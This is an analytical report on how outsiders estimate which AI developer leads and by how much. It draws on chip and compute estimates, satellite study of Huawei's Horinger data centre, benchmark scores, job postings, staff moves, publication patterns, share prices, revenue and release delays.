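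Chip sales show how much compute a country or an industry could have. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Those chips have as much computing power as two million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire fleet had nine months earlier. But Google and Anthropic both use TPUs, and the shipment figures don't show how many each company gets. National production totals also don't show how much compute a country's developers can use. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, but Chinese developers also have access to foreign chips.

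Capital spending is the least specific evidence. The largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues reported a projection of $770 billion for the year. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), part of this money pays for maintaining existing systems and for leases and power contracts for future capacity. Much of the rest never reaches a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems.

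### From chips to operations

To compare a group of chips with a particular model, an analyst has to convert the chips into FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they perform during training:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that the chips achieve in practice. They lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and when part of the cluster fails. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the calculation is

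100,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.30 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP

This is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the model that xAI released in July 2025. The result is proportional to each factor, so it would be 3.1 × 10^26 at 20 percent utilisation and 6.2 × 10^26 at 40 percent. An H100 performs about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so a 16-bit run of the same length would come to 2.3 × 10^26. An outsider who knows the exact number of chips can therefore still be wrong about the training compute by a factor of two or more.

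### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Satellite images let analysts estimate compute at sites whose owners disclose little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses them to follow xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee, and Epoch AI combines them with permits and knowledge of how companies build data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this approach to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China.

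The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones, and the buildings in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye left that zone out. That left four complete buildings. The researchers used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could remove, and from that they estimated that the computers in all four could draw a total of 286 megawatts.

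They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another, coloured ghosts around the tower's fans show that they were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in use by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in a public directory, also allows for empty racks, since about 76 percent of racks in the area are reportedly full. That leaves 170 megawatts in use.

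No image shows which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs its chips four months after selling them and that the buildings contain the models Huawei was selling at the time. They estimated that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these equal 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

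The top of that interval is nearly four times the bottom, but Horinger is clearly much smaller than the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times its capacity. That ratio is of little use for comparing developers, because Huawei's campus probably serves many customers and Anthropic has agreed to rent part of Colossus 2.

### Total compute and training compute

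Developers use their chips for experiments, final training runs that produce released models, and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. Research and development had a larger share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments, not final runs.

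The formula shows how small a final training run can be compared with a developer's whole fleet of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30 percent utilisation, all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform that many operations in about 18 hours. In practice they could not, because they are spread across many sites and most are in use for other work, but the figure explains why a company with far fewer chips can still train a competitive model. At the same utilisation, Horinger's chips could train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, in about a day and a half, and Grok 4 in four months. Both times could be longer, since Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, which would lower utilisation.

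Developers use different shares of their compute for research, so comparing their total compute can misstate how much each has for research. In the spending figures for 2025, research and training account for 60 percent of Anthropic's compute, 79 percent of MiniMax's and 95 percent of Z.ai's. Anthropic had 68 percent as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI at the end of the year. If Anthropic used 60 percent of them for research and OpenAI used half of its own, Anthropic had 82 percent as much research compute as OpenAI. These shares are rough, but they suggest that total compute exaggerated OpenAI's advantage.

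A large new site may not be used for training. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, and that it currently has no plans to train on them. An analyst who saw only the buildings could easily conclude that DeepSeek was preparing to train a much larger model.

### Compute against scores

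If compute predicts the lead, the developers with the most of it should later have the best models. Epoch AI's compute estimates for the end of 2025 can be set beside the best ECI scores of August 2026:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent interval | Best ECI score, 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 157.1 |
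| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 162.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 155.2 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 156.2 |

The five developers rank differently by compute than by score. Google had about a third more compute than Anthropic but scored five points less, and xAI had the smallest fleet of the five but scored slightly above Meta. Moonshot, which is not one of the five, scored 157.3, level with Google, although Epoch AI thinks the five probably have more compute than any other developer. The intervals on the compute estimates are wide enough that Anthropic could have had as much compute as Google, so the table can't prove that compute is irrelevant. But an outsider who ranked the five by estimated compute would have put Google ahead of Anthropic.

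The compute that went into individual models is a more direct test. These are some of the estimates that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 study of open-weight models:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 142.2 |
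| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5, used about an eleventh of the compute and scored 1.8 points lower. The 90 percent interval for Kimi K2.5's score runs from 145.1 to 154.6, so the two models may be equally capable. Grok 4 used over seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, but scored lower than both.

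Measuring the time between developers by their training compute can greatly exaggerate a lead. Kimi K2.5 used about a quarter as much compute as GPT-4, so by this measure Moonshot was nearly three years behind OpenAI. On the ECI, it was less than six months behind, because GPT-5 was the first OpenAI model to beat Kimi K2.5's score of 148.2.

The FLOP figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are educated guesses, because neither company has published its own. If the true figure for GPT-5 were three times lower, Kimi K2.5 would still have used less than a third as much compute. The comparison with Grok 4 depends on a single company, and Epoch AI thinks the model was probably inefficient for its size. Even if the estimates contain fairly large errors, the broad result would hold that similar scores can come from very different amounts of compute.

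Nobody outside the companies can repeat this test on the newest models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found no training-compute estimate in the public record up to 12 August 2026 for 19 of the 27 closed models in its sample, including every closed model from 2026. All 35 open-weight models had one. Analysts can usually calculate an estimate when a developer publishes the parameter count and the amount of training text, because training takes about six operations per active parameter per token (a fragment of a word).

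Costa selected the models for the audit, so 19 out of 27 is not an industry-wide rate. The models with known compute are mostly older or open-weight, so figures are missing for the models needed to compare today's frontier developers. Epoch AI's table, for example, lists no compute figures for GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7.

### Why followers need less

The first company to reach a level of capability usually uses more compute than those that reach it later. This fall in the compute needed to reach a given level is called catch-up efficiency. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Epoch AI also estimates that the original R1 used about a tenth as much as OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

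Part of the saving comes from better algorithms and data, which all developers accumulate over time. Between May and December 2025, DeepSeek gained 4.3 ECI points with only 5 percent more training compute. The frontier trend rises about seven points in that time, so DeepSeek improved at more than half the frontier's pace.

Followers also need less compute and money because someone else has already shown what works. They can hire the leader's researchers, read what it publishes, or reconstruct its method from hints, which lets them avoid many of the experiments that failed. Epoch AI mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Followers can also train on a stronger model's outputs, and their own compute totals do not include the compute used to build that model.

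These savings apply to levels of performance that somebody has already reached. A follower that can match last year's best model with a tenth of the compute may not be able to beat this year's with the same amount. The leader can also use the new algorithms, so a method that doubles both companies' efficiency leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. Epoch AI points out that some algorithms, including the Transformer architecture behind modern language models, bring larger gains at larger scale.

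Catching up also takes time. Epoch AI points out that even if a follower learned exactly how a new model works on the day of its release, it would still have to train its own. That might take three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Catch-up efficiency can therefore keep a lag short without eliminating it.

### What more compute still buys

Defenders of this view can accept all of these comparisons and still argue that compute decides which developer reaches new capabilities first. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google set every new ECI record in 2026, and all three are among the five developers with the most compute. Epoch AI notes that Google and OpenAI also produced the Transformer, reasoning models and scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. Developers with less compute have made discoveries too, such as DeepSeek's methods for reducing memory use and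 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, but none of these developers has yet passed the frontier through such discoveries.

The advantage comes largely from experiments. A method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and testing it at several sizes takes many chips. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy the leaders' results. A company with seven times their combined budget can test more ideas, or test the same ideas at a larger scale. The final run's FLOP count excludes these experiments, so the comparison between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 leaves out much of what OpenAI used its compute for.

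Compute also limits how many copies of a model a company can run. More copies let it serve more paying customers, whose money buys more chips. A company can also use the copies for its own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the benefit to research was noticeable at most, but expected it to become much larger within a few years. Two companies with equally capable models could then progress at very different speeds. Counting operations may understate this difference, because memory and the links between chips matter a lot when models run as agents. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

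### How far ahead compute is informative

Compute appears in the public record in stages, starting with contracts. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments in its stock-market listing papers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is thirteen times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so whether Anthropic can use all this capacity depends on how fast it grows. Construction comes next. Horinger's earlier buildings took about two years on average from shell to full operation, so Epoch AI expects the next one to open in February 2028. After chips are sold, installing them takes up to about six months, and training a model on them takes several more.

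An outsider can estimate one or two years in advance how much compute will exist, but it is harder to predict who will use it. xAI built Colossus 1, once the world's largest AI data centre, and in 2026 agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic. The deal moved about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI to Anthropic, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. Earlier estimates of each company's compute were soon out of date.

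Spending figures are more current, but a dollar does not always buy the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Anthropic spent around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reported that the third-quarter total included $5 billion of short-term capacity, at prices well above those in multi-year contracts, so Anthropic's compute probably grew more slowly than its spending. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, far more than the $19 billion Anthropic spent in the first nine months, but Anthropic still passed OpenAI's best ECI score in June.

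Compute predicts the lead most reliably when the differences are large and the period is a year or two. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute will probably not overtake them in that time, although it may stay within six months of them. When two developers' compute is within a factor of two or three, as it was among the five largest at the end of 2025, compute does not show which one will be ahead, because the estimates are too uncertain and the companies use their chips too differently. Over a few months, a new release is better evidence of which one is ahead than any count of chips.

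## What hiring, publications and market prices add

Analysts also look at whom the companies hire, what they publish and how investors value them, for clues that chip counts and test scores don't provide. Much of this evidence is about what a company intends to do or what others expect of it, and only some is about how capable its models are.

### Job postings

A company posts a job before it has hired anyone to do the work, so a posting can appear months or years before any result. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026 and found that sales had become the largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

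| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Technical roles helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development made up 3 percent of its listings, so it had about 700 openings in all. Research made up 7 percent of them, or around 50 jobs, so the small share doesn't show that OpenAI was neglecting research. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many researchers it wanted to hire for each listing. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet.

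The shares also depend on who classifies the jobs. Lindsay, in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, used an AI coding tool to classify openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and put about 40 percent of those at the first two in sales. DeepMind had 36 percent of its openings in research and only 6 percent in sales, but it has little reason to advertise sales jobs because Google's existing sales staff sell Gemini. Lindsay found just seven research postings at OpenAI and offered three explanations: the teams were full, the company was recruiting privately, or it had moved on from research to products. Each would affect OpenAI's lead differently, and the postings are consistent with all three.

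Individual postings are more useful than percentages when they reveal a project. OpenAI's chip roles show that it was trying to design its own hardware. Anthropic had no such openings and was recruiting people to oversee data centres that outside firms would build. Both companies were hiring researchers to build the simulated environments in which models learn by trial and error. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce or label training data, work that the other companies tend to outsource. If these plans for obtaining chips and data succeed, they could affect a lead a year or two later.

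### What Chinese postings show about chips

Epoch AI repeated the exercise for China in June 2026. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, searched job descriptions from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba for clues about each company's constraints. For example, a company hiring an engineer to speed up its software usually has to name the chips the software runs on.

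ByteDance advertised for an expert in CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, to work on the system that runs its main language models. This is strong evidence that it still used Nvidia chips. In another posting, it gave priority to applicants who knew Huawei's Ascend chips or those of Cambricon, another Chinese maker. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips. With 16 billion parameters, GLM-Image is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest Chinese models. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones.

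The postings also show where the companies expect to get computing capacity. Moonshot wanted staff to combine rented cloud services with its own data centres, MiniMax was recruiting people to help build data centres, and DeepSeek advertised a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. But Wu and colleagues found no posting that revealed how much foreign cloud capacity anyone was renting, and they could not tell how close any company was to doing without Nvidia. In a comparison of China and the United States, the study supports a claim about dependence on foreign chips, which matters if export controls tighten, but not an estimate of the gap in months.

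In their job postings, American developers asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience and Chinese developers for 1.6. Excluding postings that give no figure narrows the gap to 5.5 against 3.4, and part of the gap arises because Chinese developers recruit students on campus. The gap doesn't show a difference in ability, since Moonshot was level with Google on the ECI less than two months after Epoch AI collected the postings.

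### Researchers who change employers

A researcher's move to a rival is better evidence than a job advertisement because it has already happened. The most detailed recent data come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. The table shows the results, as reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), beside the ECI scores for the same month.

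| Company | Arrivals for each departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Best ECI score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 157.1 |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not reported | 155.2 |

The companies that attracted the most people relative to the number who left also had the best models. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind for each one who left. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

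Differences in growth explain part of the pattern. Suppose every company loses 10 percent of its staff each year. A company with 1,000 people that grows by 152 percent has to hire 1,620, or about 16 for each departure, while one of the same size that grows by 27 percent hires 370, or fewer than four. The first company's ratio is about four times as high, even though its employees are just as likely to leave. Zeki also describes a net loss of language-model specialists at DeepMind, because they made up 19.2 percent of those leaving and 15.6 percent of those joining. But if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind hired about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost.

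The direction of moves between particular companies is less sensitive to growth, although a fast-growing company still has more jobs to offer. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported data from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic passed OpenAI's best ECI score a year later, so in this case staff moves were an early sign of which company would gain on the other.

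Other cases count against using it as a forecast. Meta reportedly offered researchers pay packages of $200 million to $500 million in 2025, according to *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), but still had the lowest score of the four a year later. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's departure. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to start a company. Two months later, Gemini 4 Argon brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February. Much of the work on Argon probably came before the departures, so any damage may not appear until a later model.

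When researchers change employers, their moves can indicate which developer is ahead, but can also help one that is behind catch up. People join a company partly because they think it is ahead or expect its shares to rise, so their choices reflect the judgement of well-informed insiders. They also know which experiments failed at their last employer, and this knowledge, much of it unpublished, can save the new one months of work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces nearly every significant frontier model back through people who worked at OpenAI, which itself recruited heavily from Google Brain. A senior researcher's move from OpenAI to Anthropic may therefore be evidence that Anthropic is ahead, a reason to expect it to catch up, or both.

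Larger studies of employment records support the idea that hiring spreads knowledge, but they do not measure model capability. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million records to map moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. Of the American firms at the centre of the AI network in one year, 72.6 percent were still there the next, compared with 90.5 percent in other kinds of work. A firm whose position improved by one standard deviation had a market value about 2.3 percent higher the following year, after adjusting for the size of its AI workforce. This difference is small, and the data end before most of the current competition began.

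This way of catching up is probably less effective between countries. A Fortune (2026) article on staff leaving the American start-up Thinking Machines noted that Chinese developers do not compete for the same pool of people as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. A resignation at Anthropic therefore threatens its lead over OpenAI more than its lead over the Chinese developer Moonshot.

### What companies publish

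A full technical report gives the figures that analysts use to estimate training compute, along with the model's architecture and the main steps of its training method, which rivals can copy. Chinese developers of open-weight models still publish much of this, but the leading American companies mostly don't. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

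Stanford researchers also score developers on 100 indicators of openness. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average fell by 17 points in a year to 41. That exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four low scorers: DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney with 14 each. Without the newcomers, the average would have been about 50. Some companies' scores still fell sharply, OpenAI's by 14 points and Meta's by 29. Google, OpenAI and xAI scored nothing for basic information about the model itself. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the scores, companies are most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release.

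Delays are as much of a problem as omissions. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, as summarised by Nolan, that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Anyone who relies on these papers to learn Google's methods is at least six months out of date, which is longer than most estimates of the gap between frontier developers.

Counting papers is even less useful, because companies choose which results to publish. Industry produced more than 90 percent of notable models in 2025, but it accounted for six of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. Google and Stanford University tied for first among organisations in 2024 with seven each, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in Stanford HAI's list of 15 leading institutions. This count would put Google far ahead of both. Comparisons between countries have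 the same problem. China accounted for 17.8 percent of AI publications in 2024 and the United States for 7.3 percent, although the United States released more notable models and led on every index.

The published literature as a whole has become more open over the same years. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and found that the share with both open code and open data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024, while the number of papers increased tenfold. The companies with the best models were releasing less, which a reader of conference papers could easily miss. Researchers still pay close attention to what companies do publish. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that engagement with industry-funded work had increased since 2020, even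 as its share of papers fell by 14 percent.

### When silence is informative

If companies withhold their best results, a sudden absence of papers might be a clue. The best-known example comes from nuclear physics. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron striking them, and the American journal *Physical Review* printed their report. Early in 1942 Flyorov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no responses, and he noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret because it could lead to a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

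The inference was sound because fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics, and its leading researchers had published quickly and openly until 1940. Many of them fell silent at about the same time, and it was unlikely that they had all lost interest. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows why this matters:

odds after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence if there is a secret project ÷ chance of silence if there is not)

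Silence is weak evidence where secrecy is routine, as two examples with invented numbers illustrate. Suppose Flyorov had started with a 10 percent belief in a secret project, or odds of 1 to 9. If silence was 90 percent likely with a project and 5 percent likely without one, it was 18 times as likely with a project, so the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. Now suppose an analyst gives a 10 percent chance that an AI company has made a major discovery. The company rarely publishes its methods, so silence is 95 percent likely if it has made the discovery and 85 percent likely if it has not. The analyst's estimate should rise only to about 11 percent.

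Even in 1942, the missing papers showed that a project probably existed but did not show how far it had got. The Americans did not start up the first nuclear reactor until December, eight months after Flyorov's letter. Soviet intelligence had also obtained British documents about a bomb in 1941, so the journals were not the government's only source.

A change in a company's publishing habits would be more informative than continued silence. If DeepSeek, which has usually described its training methods in detail, published a strong model without a technical report, analysts would have reason to ask what it was protecting, but the answer could be commercial. DeepMind's embargo was also a change of habit. It was meant to stop competitors from benefiting from its research, and a company has that motive whether it is ahead or just behind. Some companies now announce results instead of hiding them,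 including mathematical proofs by unreleased models.

### Share prices

Investors have a financial reason to work out which company is ahead, and share prices reflect their judgement every trading day. But prices can change much faster than a developer's lead. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 when it joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 and had fallen to around $95 by the afternoon (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). They closed just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), on a day when American stock indexes reached seven-month lows. The company lost 13 percent of its value between the opening and the close, although its lead over OpenAI can hardly have changed much in those hours.

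A share price reflects expected profits, interest rates and the mood of the market as well as any view investors have about capability. For Google and xAI, it also reflects the parent company's other businesses, such as advertising at Alphabet and rockets at SpaceX. Prices can also react late. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but the sharp fall in Nvidia's shares that commentators blamed on it came a week later. Benchmark tests run during that week could have shown how R1 compared with other models.

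Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, tested whether financial markets distinguish between types of model. The study covers 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, of which 23 were open-weight and 24 closed, and examines American government bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Because releases often fall close together, a single day can be three days after one and five days before another. Björkegren handled this with a regression of the form

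daily change in yield = general trend + effects of nearby open releases + effects of nearby closed releases + noise

with a separate effect for each day of the window. Adding up the daily effects gives the total movement around a typical release of each type. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The difference of 27 to 30 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the two movements roughly cancelled out.

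A secondary test in the same paper is more relevant to measuring a lead. Björkegren divided the releases by how far each model was from the frontier, using scores from LMArena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Bond yield movements did not differ meaningfully between releases of models close to the frontier and releases of models far behind it. The results for technology shares were too noisy to support a conclusion. The paper's main finding depends on the assumption that companies did not time open and closed releases around other economic news. Even if that finding is right, it concerns how a model is distributed and does not measure the distance between two companies.

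Share prices respond to frontier releases taken together. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured each firm's exposure to AI by how closely its share price followed growth in AI use, based on 380 trillion tokens of traffic through the OpenRouter service. Around releases by frontier companies, the most exposed firms gained 1.7 percent more over five days than the least exposed. The response to other releases was weaker. This suggests that investors can distinguish important releases from minor ones, but these firms are mostly AI's customers and competitors, and their gains do not show which developer is ahead.

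### Revenue and prediction markets

Revenue reflects capability more directly, since customers pay for what a model can do for them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game, and estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. *硅谷AI大逃杀* (DoNews, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $65 billion within months, while OpenAI's was $40 billion. The $65 billion figure is plausible, because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to about $68 billion a year.

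Converted into time, these figures mean that OpenAI would need four to five months at its usual growth rate to go from $40 billion to $65 billion. On the ECI in the same month, it was less than one month behind Anthropic. Sales depend on prices, computing capacity and the number of business customers, so a company's revenue lead can be several times longer than its capability lead. Revenue also comes after the model that earns it. Todd acknowledges that Anthropic's growth may have come partly from taking market share and could slow once it had caught up. Google is missing from the comparison because outsiders can't separate Gemini's revenue from the rest of the company's.

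Prediction markets let traders bet directly on which company will rank first. A typical contract pays one dollar if a named company has the top model on a chosen leaderboard at the end of the month, so a price of 70 cents implies roughly a 70 percent chance. Polymarket, a large prediction market, has used LMArena's rankings to settle such contracts. The price reflects both public tests and rumours of coming releases, and a trader with inside knowledge could move it before any announcement. But the contract pays the same whether the company leads by one point or by fifty. A price of 95 cents shows that traders are confident about who will be first, but the lead could be two weeks or a year.

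A different contract could measure the forward-looking gap. Suppose Anthropic reaches a given ECI score in November, and traders can bet on whether Google will reach it by the end of January, February or March. If the February contract costs 50 cents, traders think Google is as likely as not to match Anthropic within about three months. The estimate would still depend on enough people trading and on Epoch AI not revising the score later.

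Release dates are easier to bet on, but the market may give little warning. Björkegren notes that the Polymarket price for the week of GPT-5's release began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before OpenAI released it.

### Which signals could change an estimate by a month

A publication could immediately change the estimate of a company's lead if it shows when the company first had a capability. Suppose Google published benchmark results in October for a model it had finished in April. An analyst who had dated the capability to October would have to move that date back six months, then correct for any similar delay at a rival. Few papers include the date a capability was first achieved, and it can't be worked out from the number of papers a company publishes.

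Revenue could affect estimates of a lead indirectly, by helping analysts choose between indexes. Kimi K3 was about three months further behind on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to agentic tasks. Todd describes a similar disagreement about Claude Mythos Preview, which was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index but represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version. If customers keep paying much more for models that do well on agentic work, an analyst interested in economic usefulness has a reason to prefer the index that gives it more weight. That choice alone could change an estimate by several months, although preferring one index for this purpose would not show that the other measures general capability badly.

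The departure of a whole research team could justify changing a forecast of the gap for the following year by a month or more, especially if the team led the training of the company's main models. It should not change the estimate of today's gap, which is based on models that already exist. A single resignation, a new set of job postings or a jump in the share price is too ambiguous to justify changing even the forecast. The price in a prediction market on the best model can be converted into months only if the market covers dates or margins.

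## The view that the leader's best models are not public

A release date shows when the public got a capability, but the company had it earlier. Before the release, its staff can use the model for their own research. People who hold this view think a lead consists of what a developer has internally, so public scores describe an earlier stage of the competition.

Delaney and Acharya made this case in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025), shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI already had another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it would not release that model for months. GPT-5 was OpenAI's newest public model but not its best, at least in mathematics. Delaney and Acharya expected companies to hold back more as models became useful for AI research, because selling such a model would give rivals the same help.

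### Correcting a lead for release delays

The release delay is the time between a model existing inside a company and its public release. Suppose the leader has a capability internally on date L and releases it after a delay of d_L, while the follower has it on date F and releases it after a delay of d_F. Outsiders see only the releases, so the lead they observe is

observed lead = (F + d_F) − (L + d_L)

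The true lead is F − L, and rearranging gives

true lead = observed lead + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

An invented example shows the correction at work:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Model exists internally | 1 January | 1 August |
| Public release | 1 April | 1 September |
| Release delay | three months | one month |

Suppose the leader has a model on 1 January and releases it three months later, and the follower has a comparable model on 1 August and releases it one month later. The releases are five months apart, but the true lead is 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 months. If the release dates were the same but both companies had waited three months, the follower would have had its model on 1 June, and the true lead would be five months. The gap between releases equals the true lead whenever both companies wait equally long. If the follower waits longer than the leader,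 the release dates exaggerate the lead and can even put the wrong company first.

Correcting for only one developer's delay introduces a new error. In this example, an analyst who knew the leader's delay but not the follower's would estimate a lead of eight months. scaling01 dated Mythos Preview by its launch partly because outsiders did not know when the other companies' models had become available internally.

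The formula applies to a capability that both companies have already released, but the gap between their internal models can differ from the public one. If both companies wait three months before releasing a model, the gap between their internal models today is the gap the public will see in three months. The internal and public gaps are the same while the lead is stable, but if the lead is growing, the internal gap is already larger.

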